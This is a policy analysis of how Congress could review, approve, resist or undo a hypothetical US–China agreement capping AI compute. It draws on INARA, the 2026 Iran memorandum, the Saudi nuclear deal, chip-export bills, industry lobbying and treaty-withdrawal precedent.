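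The sanctions relief went ahead even though, in the House's view, the review period had never started and Obama had no authority to waive the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service notes that a resolution of one house could not change how INARA operated.

A compute agreement could easily have the same problem. The main text might let inspectors enter every large data center, while a separate document between China and the inspection body set the rules for sites near military bases. Congress could not judge this access without the second document. A review law should require the president to submit such documents, even if the United States is not a party to them, and to refuse any agreement whose inspection terms he cannot obtain.

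### Did Congress gain anything?

Jonas and Davidson argue that INARA was worse than its supporters claimed because it gives a political commitment some of the legitimacy of a treaty without the same scrutiny, which will encourage presidents to avoid treaties. A deal under INARA survives unless two-thirds of both houses oppose it, whereas a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Jonas and Davidson also criticize the drafting because the 60-day period for deals submitted around the August recess applied only in 2015, so a president who submits one in a later August leaves Congress just 30 days to review it.

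The criticism that the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) is a poor way to block a deal is hard to answer, because opponents had majorities in both houses in September 2015 and still could not stop the Iran deal. The claim that INARA encourages presidents to avoid treaties is weaker. Obama was already negotiating a political commitment when Congress passed the act, and presidents had preferred executive agreements for decades.

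The case for INARA is that it gave Congress more information and time than it would otherwise have had. At the time, no general law required the president even to tell Congress about a political commitment. Under INARA, Congress got the text within five days, a verification report, hearings and two months in which Obama could not begin sanctions relief. For a compute deal, two months might be long enough for independent experts to find that a conversion table undercounted China's chips, and negotiators could still correct the table before any American chips were shipped.

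INARA also gave Congress a stronger power after the review. Every 90 days, the president had to certify that Iran was complying. If he did not, party leaders could introduce a bill to restore the sanctions, and a simple majority of the Senate could pass it without facing a filibuster. Trump declined to certify the deal in October 2017, but Congress did not use this power to restore the sanctions, even though Republicans controlled both houses. The United States stayed in the deal until Trump withdrew the following year.

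### The June 2026 memorandum with Iran

INARA is still in force, and a new agreement tested it this year. On June 14, in the fourth month of the US-Iran war, Trump announced a memorandum of understanding with Iran. The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* reported that the memorandum was meant to end the war, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and start 60 days of talks on Iran's nuclear program and US sanctions. The two governments had signed it electronically but had not published the text.

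Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, expected any nuclear deal to come to Congress for a vote. Others, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, thought the memorandum with Iran did not have to. Hawley called it "a template for further negotiations," according to Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026), and Republican leaders were moving toward his view. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who had helped write INARA, thought the answer depended on the text. He was not sure that the president had to submit the memorandum if it dealt only with the ceasefire and shipping and left nuclear matters for later.

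Accounts of the terms suggest that INARA probably applied. *Is Trump Required to Submit the Iran-U.S. Memorandum of Understanding to Congress*, published by the Iranian news agency ABNA, reported that Iran would keep its nuclear activities at their current level during the talks and that Washington would ease some sanctions, especially on energy. Even a temporary promise to freeze nuclear activities is clearly related to the nuclear program. INARA's wording supports this reading, because Congress expressly exempted the 2013 interim nuclear deal from most of the law's requirements, presumably thinking that interim deals would otherwise be covered.

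Tess Bridgeman and Jack Goldsmith, former government lawyers from different political camps, agreed that INARA applied, according to ABNA. But Goldsmith doubted that Congress or the courts could make Trump follow it. Jonas and Davidson had warned in 2022 that if a president decides a deal is not an "agreement" under INARA, members of Congress can sue him, but a court would probably dismiss the case.

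Trump said on June 16 that he was willing to send the memorandum to Congress, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). Iran International's *White House details US-Iran memorandum to Congress* reported that officials briefed congressional leaders and senior members of the foreign affairs committees by phone two days later. A phone call does not satisfy INARA, which requires the text, the verification report and a certification. ABNA reported soon after the signing that the administration had not submitted the memorandum or said whether it thought INARA applied. It is unclear whether the administration submitted anything later. The war was still going on in early December.

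A compute agreement might also begin with a short document that promises a temporary freeze and further talks. Suppose the two presidents agreed to stop adding chips for 60 days while they negotiated the 10 million ceiling, and Washington approved the export of 100,000 chips to China as a sign of good faith. The White House could call this a framework for talks, but the chips would be shipped before Congress saw a final text. A review law should therefore say that any chip relief linked to negotiations starts the review, whatever the document is called.

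### The Saudi nuclear agreement

Congress is now reviewing a different nuclear deal under an older law. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can sell it nuclear reactors or fuel. An agreement that contains the required safeguards against nuclear weapons can take effect after a review period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. An agreement that lacks a required safeguard normally needs a joint resolution of approval.

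Trump's administration signed a 30-year civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia on July 22, 2026, and submitted it to Congress on August 24. The law counts 90 days while Congress is in session, according to AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026), and the count did not start until September 14. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) gives December 13 as the end of the review. This method prevents a president from using up most of the review period during a summer recess, as he could under INARA.

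Opponents also have a better chance of getting a vote than in 2015, because the Atomic Energy Act limits debate on the resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reported in December that aides from both parties expected a close result but doubted there would be enough votes to override a veto.

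The review has produced information and pressure. Officials from two departments briefed senators several times, the energy secretary called individual members, and the head of the IAEA spoke to Democratic senators about inspections. But the administration classified two side letters to the agreement and refused requests from both parties to release them. Senators can read the letters but cannot tell voters what they find wrong with them.

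The timing also helps Trump, because the review ends in December, before Democrats take over both houses from Republicans in January. Once it ends, opponents would need an ordinary law to stop the agreement, and he could veto that as well.

A compute deal signed this winter could benefit from a similar gap. Suppose a law like INARA already covered chips and the president submitted a deal on December 20. The 30-day review would end on January 19. Any resolution pending in the old Congress would expire on January 3, leaving the new Congress about 16 days to hold hearings and pass another. A rule that restarted the clock when a new Congress convened would give it the full 30 days.

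### Reviewing chip exports license by license

The AI OVERWATCH Act would subject chip exports to a form of congressional review. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–2 in January, despite White House opposition. The bill would set two thresholds of chip performance, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Above the lower one, exporters would need a license, which Congress could block by joint resolution. Above the higher one, the bill would prohibit exports to China and other countries of concern.

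The bill gives Congress little power over sales of chips between the thresholds. A sale could go ahead unless Congress stopped it, and a president who supported the sale could veto a resolution against it. China could not buy chips above the higher threshold unless Congress passed a new law.

MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports instead that two congressional committees would have to approve each license within 30 days. That requirement would almost certainly be unconstitutional after *Chadha*, because the committees would decide what the law allows without a vote of either house or a chance for the president to veto the decision.

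Suppose chip relief allowed China to buy 2 million mid-range chips through 40 licenses for 50,000 each. Congress could examine every license, but opponents would need up to 40 separate two-thirds majorities to block them all. They would do better to seek one vote on the whole program before the first shipment.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3 to add the bill to the annual defense bill. Congress has not yet enacted it. The latest version would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, although a November account of the revised bill described a permanent ban. It is unclear whether the latest version still lets Congress block individual licenses.

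### Reporting spoken and nonbinding deals

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to report to Congress international agreements that it does not submit as treaties. When Jonas and Davidson wrote in 2022, the requirement covered only legally binding agreements, and officials had up to 60 days after an agreement took effect to report it.

Congress expanded the law that December. The State Department must now give congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new agreements, with their texts. The list must also include some nonbinding instruments, mainly those likely to have a significant effect on US foreign policy. The chair or senior minority member of one of those committees can also ask in writing for a particular instrument. A written but nonbinding promise to limit each country to 10 million H100-equivalents would almost certainly qualify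 as significant.

A spoken promise is harder to classify. The State Department's rules require officials to put a binding oral agreement into writing so that they can report it. But the rule for nonbinding deals applies to "instruments" and requires officials to submit their text, so an administration could argue that it doesn't cover a conversation between two presidents. The law also exempts nonbinding instruments that officials make under military or intelligence authorities.

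The understanding on AI and military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November could go unreported to Congress because the governments published no text and the Pentagon would presumably carry it out. Legislators can still ask about it at hearings or refuse to fund related programs.

Even when the Case-Zablocki Act applies, it does not make the president wait before carrying out a deal. If he made a nonbinding chip deal on the first day of a month and the Commerce Department issued licenses the next day, Congress might not receive the text until the following month, when the chips might already be on their way to China.

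### What review could do to the fictional deal

If a version of INARA covered the fictional agreement, congressional review could freeze chip relief for China but could not cap the four American companies' chips. If the review period ended without a disapproval resolution, China would get its chips and the companies would keep all of theirs.

INARA "does not require a vote by Congress" for an agreement to begin. Chinese negotiators might see the end of the review as a sign that Congress accepted the deal, but a cloud company could correctly say that Congress had imposed no duty on it.

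Delay could also make it harder for the United States to meet its obligations. If the companies kept adding 250,000 H100-equivalents a month, a 57-day delay would raise the American excess to nearly 2.5 million. A review law should therefore also tie any future quotas to holdings at the date of signature.

### Two possible review acts

Congress could write a review act that lets chip relief proceed unless Congress disapproves, or one that blocks relief until Congress approves. The outlines below define an agreement the same way but differ in what happens if Congress does nothing.

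| Clause | Disapproval act | Approval act |
|---|---|---|
| Deals covered | Any US–China deal that limits compute or offers chip relief, including temporary, nonbinding and spoken deals | The same |
| Documents | Full text, side agreements, inspection terms and a verification report within five days | The same |
| Review period | 60 days in session, starting when the secretary of state certifies that the documents are complete | The same |
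| Chip relief | Frozen during the review and while Congress considers a veto | Frozen until an approval law takes effect |
| Vote | Limited debate on a resolution of disapproval | Limited debate on a bill that approves the deal and sets company quotas |
| If Congress does nothing | Relief can begin | Relief stays frozen |
| American cap | Needs a separate law | Part of the approval bill |
| Later changes | A new review for more relief or an extension | A new vote for more relief, an extension or a lower ceiling than the law allows |

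Both acts would be consistent with *Chadha*, because Congress would block or approve relief only by passing a law in the normal way. They would limit the president's use of the export control powers Congress has given him, but would not forbid him to negotiate with China or make a political promise.

The next table assumes that every member votes, that the president and vice president support the deal, and that the limits on debate prevent a filibuster.

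| | Disapproval act | Approval act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to win the votes | Opponents of the deal | Supporters of the deal |
| House votes they need | 290 | 218 |
| Senate votes they need | 67 | 50 and the vice president |
| What the other side needs to stop them | 146 representatives or 34 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |

In the Senate that convenes in January, all 56 members of the Democratic caucus would need the votes of 11 Republicans as well to block a deal under the disapproval act. Under the approval act, the president could get a deal approved with Democratic votes alone. The opposition that the Iran deal faced in 2015 would have defeated it under an approval act.

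The approval act suits a mutual cap much better. The president needs Congress to pass quotas anyway, so requiring him to win that vote before he grants relief adds little burden beyond delay. It also prevents the worst outcome for the United States, in which China receives chips and Congress then refuses to pass the cap. The limits on debate should still let members amend the companies' quotas within the 10 million total.

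For a deal in which only China limits its chips, the approval act would take away the president's power to carry out the American side without Congress, giving him a strong reason to veto it. Supporters would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto, or would have to attach the act to a bill he wanted to sign. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) won almost unanimous support partly because members were voting on a procedure before they had seen the deal. Congress would probably have the best chance of passing either review act before talks on a cap produced a text.

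If Congress could pass only the disapproval act, it could add a clause that delayed all relief until a separate law set the companies' quotas. But passing that law would require almost the same vote as the approval act.

Either act would also need a stronger safeguard than INARA has against a president who claims that the act does not apply. Courts have little power to review export licensing decisions, and members of Congress probably could not sue. Congress could make exporters responsible as well. If the law prohibited companies from shipping the restricted chips to China until the review had ended or an approval law was in force, a seller such as Nvidia would risk penalties by relying on a doubtful license. If a later administration could still impose those penalties several years afterward, the seller's lawyers would have a reason to insist that the president submit the deal to Congress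 first.

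## Industry opposition and where it can stop a cap

Chipmakers would object to penalties for shipping chips before a review ended, and cloud companies would object much more strongly to a law that capped their fleets. But the AI industry would be divided over the fictional agreement. Chip relief would give chipmakers new customers, and scarcity could let companies that own data centers charge more. AI laboratories that rent computing would have to pay those higher prices.

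### What each part of the industry would lose or gain

The four cloud companies immediately lose 2 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $62 billion to buy new at the price MIRI's draft implies. The companies' real counterparts spend far more than that every year. In February, Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centers and chips.

The companies would lose more from forgone growth. If they would otherwise have added 250,000 H100-equivalents a month, they would have owned 27 million after five years, so a ceiling of 10 million would leave them with 63% less. But they would save about $465 billion by not buying the additional chips, and scarcity would let them charge more for the chips they kept. A 20% rise in rental prices would replace the revenue from the 2 million chips they gave up, and a larger rise would leave them earning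 more than before the cap. Some cloud companies might therefore tolerate a cap, as long as it bound their rivals too.

AI laboratories that rent most of their computing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would pay the higher prices and might lose capacity first. Suppose the second company, which has to give up 600,000 of its 3.6 million H100-equivalents, uses 2.4 million itself and rents out 1.2 million. If it took all 600,000 from its rental business, its customers would lose half their capacity while its own AI projects lost nothing. Smaller developers would be in the same position with less bargaining power. Exempting owners of up to 100 H100-equivalents would not help a startup that rents 1,000.

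Chipmakers would probably lose more from the cap than they gained from chip relief. In the example, American sales of 250,000 chips a month are worth about $93 billion a year. China would have room for almost 8.9 million more H100-equivalents under its own ceiling. At the same price, supplying all of them would bring American companies $275 billion, or $55 billion a year for five years, but Chinese companies would surely buy some from Huawei.

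Still, $55 billion a year is far more than Nvidia earns in China now. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company made $2.4 billion there in the three months to October, from less advanced chips. By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia would benefit most if the US eased export controls on chips without capping American compute.

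Few investors in these businesses seem to expect a cap. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported that Wall Street expected data center construction to continue largely as planned despite the September calls to slow AI development. An agreement could therefore make share prices fall suddenly. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, and that the board reinstated him after President Donald Trump lobbied it directly. A president whose own agreement caused a fall that large might abandon it before Congress voted.

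### What companies mean by pacing

Many people in the industry now say AI development should slow down, but they rarely mean a limit on chips. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, some of them senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier," as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and their request did not mention a limit on compute.

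OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A binding cap would solve that problem better than a pledge, so some signatories might support a cap. But they signed as individuals and cannot commit their employers.

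Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He added that pacing does not mean halting training.

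His ideas for China include a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. He compared it to the SALT missile limits and thought it barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, objected that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. This objection is much weaker against a stock ceiling, because inspectors can count chips.

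In a second essay on November 30, however, Amodei proposed that regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he preferred this to limits on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted Washington to keep its export controls (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei, the most prominent supporter of pacing among company leaders, would thus have reasons to object to both halves of the fictional agreement.

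Altman agreed with the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he welcomed a federal framework but said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He also wrote, "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella supported deliberate pacing but said a handful of companies must not control AI. None of these statements endorses a legal limit on how many chips a company may own.

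Companies can also keep control of a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can tell when the training starts.

Huang has been openly skeptical of the laboratories' warnings. Days before Amodei's first essay, he suggested that the laboratories stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia and AMD argue that overly broad export restrictions would speed up China's own chip development, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. This argument supports easing export restrictions, but it gives Nvidia no reason to accept a cap on its American customers.

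### Lobbying over the defense bill

Nvidia won an important fight over chip exports in December 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, and its supporters wanted to put it in the annual defense bill. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers, but the White House lobbied against it alongside Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and leading legislators on December 3, and Congress left the act out of the defense bill.

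Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the act, also had plenty of money, so spending does not fully explain the defeat. Nvidia's main advantage was probably White House support, which it would not have against a compute cap that the president himself had negotiated.

A year later, Nvidia has been much less successful. In September, it and AMD pressed the administration to have chip restrictions removed from the next defense bill. Huang's scandal and large Democratic gains in the midterm elections followed. Eastland reports that by December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills in the defense bill, one of which was the AI OVERWATCH Act. The other two would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips and further restrict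 sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The defense bill has not yet become law, but Trump would find it hard to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution noted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending in it. Supporters of a cap could likewise attach company quotas to a bill that opponents do not want to defeat.

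However, the method depends on a few people. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose approval the three bills needed. The equipment industry also won a concession. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the latest draft lets them ask the US government for permission.

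The fight over chip tracking is a reason to treat industry claims about feasibility with caution. An industry group that included Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that executives warned tracking rules would discourage export deals. But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips. Cloud companies might likewise find a national chip register easier to build once Congress seemed likely to require one.

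### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry spent more than $110 million on the midterms. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* identifies Anthropic and the investor Ben Horowitz as donors.

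| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates had safe seats. The two networks spent mostly in primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

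Leading the Future had its clearest success in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. The victory led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation.

Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, also lost despite spending by Leading the Future and its allies. NDTV Profit puts their spending on her race at more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts it at $4.8 million. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

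These results suggest that industry spending can decide a primary but cannot easily overcome public opinion in a general election. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, thought members of Congress would now fear those voters more than industry spending.

Opponents of a cap can block it in the Senate without a majority, because 41 senators can sustain a filibuster and Republicans will hold 44 seats. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Public First might not help supporters of a cap much, since Anthropic is its largest known donor and Amodei prefers other rules.

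### Chemical weapons, refrigerants and Kyoto

American companies have sometimes supported international limits on their own industries. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Its members did not sell chemical weapons, so the convention threatened none of their main products. They would have to report on certain chemicals and admit inspectors, but the association had helped negotiators design those procedures and protect trade secrets. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

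Makers of refrigerant gases had a commercial reason to support the AIM Act and the Kigali Amendment. Honeywell and Chemours had invested in replacements for HFCs and expected sales to rise as countries phased HFCs out. A 2018 study for industry groups estimated that joining Kigali would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027. The amendment also restricts trade in HFCs with countries that haven't joined it, starting in 2033.

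Neither reason applies well to a compute cap. Computing is the cloud companies' main product, and they cannot avoid the cap by switching to a better chip, because a faster chip uses more allowances. Companies that sell more efficient software might welcome a cap, but they have much less political influence than cloud companies and Nvidia. Washington could copy the trade incentive by withholding chip relief until Congress passed the quotas. That would give chipmakers some reason to lobby for the cap, though in the example they would still lose more in the United States than they could gain in China.

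The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the more worrying precedent. It required developed countries to limit greenhouse gas emissions but set no limits for China or other developing countries. Oil, coal, electricity and car companies fought it through the Global Climate Coalition. In July 1997, five months before governments finished the text, the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which said the United States should not sign an agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits in the same period or seriously harmed the American economy.

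Business groups started a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol in September 1997. The advertisements cannot explain the Senate's vote that July, but they probably helped keep its opposition firm. Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, was also protecting coal miners, whose union opposed the agreement. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate for approval, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. According to State Department notes for a June 2001 meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, Bush rejected it partly because of the coalition's input.

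The fictional agreement meets the Senate's first condition on paper, because the United States and China have the same ceiling. Opponents would answer that only American companies would have to give anything up at first. They could also repeat the argument about economic harm, which would be stronger in a year when companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Supporters have one advantage that Kyoto's supporters lacked, which is that many voters already want fewer data centers near their homes, while few wanted higher fuel bills.

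### Where opponents can act

Some routes to a binding cap give opponents more chances to stop it than others. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that the bill can be filibustered.

| Stage | Treaty followed by a statute | One statute passed by both houses | President acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Foreign Relations can delay the treaty, and other committees can delay the statute | Several committees in each house can delay the bill | No committee vote unless a review law requires one |
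| Senate floor | 34 senators can defeat the treaty, and 41 can block the statute | 41 senators can block the bill | No vote unless Congress tries to stop the deal |
| House floor | A majority can reject the statute | A majority can reject the bill | No vote unless Congress tries to stop the deal |
| Appropriations | Congress can refuse money for quotas and inspectors | The same | Congress can bar agencies from spending money on the deal |
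| Rulemaking | Companies can press for exemptions and favorable chip ratings | The same | Companies can contest any new rule under an old statute |
| Courts | Companies can challenge the statute and the agency's rules | The same | Companies can also argue that no law authorizes the cap |

A cap bill would need support from more than one committee. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, Commerce oversees much of the technology industry, and Foreign Relations handles agreements with other governments. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the three chip bills, is in line to chair Banking in January. She might accept limits on American data centers but oppose more chip exports to China.

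Putting the whole bargain into one bill is risky because opponents of different parts can combine to block it. Suppose 25 senators oppose the cap and another 20 oppose only chip relief. Their 45 votes would be enough to block the bill, although 75 senators would support the cap as a separate bill and 80 would support chip relief. Cloud companies could therefore help stop the cap by funding a campaign against selling chips to China, without defending their own data centers.

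Opponents who lose these votes can try again when Congress decides on spending. After Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, Congress barred the EPA from using its funds to issue rules implementing the agreement until the Senate approved it. Representative Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, had promoted the restriction. A similar clause could stop the Commerce Department from issuing allowances or paying inspectors. Funding the department through company fees would not remove this risk, because a later law could also restrict how it spent them.

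Rulemaking attracts much less public attention and suits companies with many lawyers and engineers. If the four companies owned 3 million H100-equivalents of one chip type and persuaded the agency to lower its rating by 10%, they would free up 300,000 allowances, which is more than the smallest company's entire cut of 200,000. Some of the conversion table should therefore be in the agreement itself, where China would have a reason to object if a rating were too low.

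Companies could gain a great deal from delay in court, even if they eventually lost. Each year of suspension would use up a fifth of the agreement's term. If a judge suspended the quota for only the largest company during its lawsuit, the United States would be 800,000 over its ceiling. Congress could shorten the delay by sending all challenges directly to one appeals court. It did this for the law on TikTok's sale, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after that law passed.

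A president who acts alone avoids most of the votes in the table but faces the greatest risk in court. This approach is also the easiest for companies to resist, because they can keep buying chips and wait for the president to sue them or find a statute that supports the order.

### Terms that might reduce opposition

Equal limits on rivals would probably do the most to reduce opposition from AI laboratories, since their employees say competition prevents the laboratories from slowing down alone. Congress would have to extend that protection to companies that rent compute, which it could do by requiring owners to cut their own use and their customers' capacity by the same proportion. In the earlier example, the second company's customers would then lose 200,000 of their 1.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 600,000. A statutory cap would also avoid much of the antitrust problem that Amodei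 raised, because companies would be obeying government quotas rather than agreeing on limits among themselves.

Confidentiality would probably matter most to companies with custom chips. Limiting inspections to chip counts would address much of their concern, but companies would still lose capacity under a cap.

Congress could help offset that loss by paying companies the estimated market value of the 2 million surplus chips, $31 billion to $62 billion, even if the Constitution did not require it. The payment might satisfy a company with many old chips, but it would be less attractive to one that expected to double its fleet, because it would not make up for five years of lost growth.

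Free, tradable allowances would be more valuable to existing owners, who would keep the roughly $30 billion a year that an auction would raise. Newcomers would have to buy from their competitors or from a small reserve.

Critics already accuse the leading laboratories of wanting rules that hurt their competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the laboratories' proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name." Investor Michael Burry described the calls for a slowdown as self-serving, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said companies that feared superintelligence could simply agree not to build it.

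Sacks's suggestion does not account for the pressure each company faces when its rivals continue. The complaint about market power is harder to dismiss, and it would apply more strongly to a chip ceiling than to the safety rules Amodei proposed. A small company can hire auditors to meet safety rules, but under a ceiling it cannot expand unless someone else gives up an allowance. With a 5% reserve, the four existing owners would start with 95% of the permitted chips.

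Congress could make the reserve grow by 500,000 allowances a year, until it reached 2.5 million in the fifth year. The largest company's quota would fall from 3.8 million to 3.0 million over that time, so that company would probably fight this version harder. But senators such as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who want to stop data center construction, might vote against a law that gave the largest compute owners $30 billion a year in free allowances.

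One compromise would be to auction a quarter of the allowances from the start and use the money to buy the surplus chips. At $3,000 each a year, 2.5 million allowances would raise $37.5 billion over five years, enough to cover the lower compensation estimate of $31 billion. The four companies would pay for much of their own compensation if they won most of the auctions, but a newcomer could bid against them on equal terms.

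## How each kind of agreement can be ended

President Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the fictional agreement took effect in mid-2027, a new president would take office about a year and a half into its five years. Chinese negotiators would want to know how much of it the new president could undo.

A president who disliked the agreement could withdraw from it, probably without anyone's approval, or persuade Congress to repeal the statute that caps companies' compute. The president could also keep both the agreement and the statute but stop enforcing the cap, which requires no formal step.

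### Leaving a treaty

The Constitution sets out how presidents make treaties but not how they end them. In the 19th century, presidents usually withdrew from treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate, but since Franklin Roosevelt's time they have mostly acted alone, as Mulligan recounts.

In December 1978, President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. The treaty let either side leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislators' approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether they were right.

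Four justices, in an opinion by William Rehnquist, thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Lewis Powell thought courts could answer it, but only after legislators had formally opposed the president. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because the president decides which foreign governments to recognize. No majority held that a president may leave any treaty he chooses. But lower courts have since followed Rehnquist's reasoning, and in 2002 a judge dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over President George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

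Congress later tried to slow US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before notifying the other countries of a withdrawal. The Trump administration notified them in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the United States left in November.

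In September 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional. Mulligan reports that this was the first time the executive branch had claimed an exclusive power to leave treaties, free from restriction by Congress. The office's opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts, and some scholars think this one goes too far. A president who wanted to leave a compute treaty could still rely on the opinion.

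Trump has since decided to leave a more prominent treaty, the UN climate convention. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) reports that on January 7, 2026, he announced US withdrawal from more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including the convention. It adds that the Senate had approved the convention unanimously in 1992 and that no country had ever left it. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026), dates the withdrawal notification to February 27, 2026, and says the withdrawal takes effect a year later, so the United States is still a party.

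Trump's decision to leave the climate treaty that the Senate approved in 1992 is probably lawful. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith wrote in Just Security that, under the mainstream view, a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute limits withdrawal. They found no such limit here. Other scholars argue that presidents' habit of leaving treaties does not prove they have the legal power to do so, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*.

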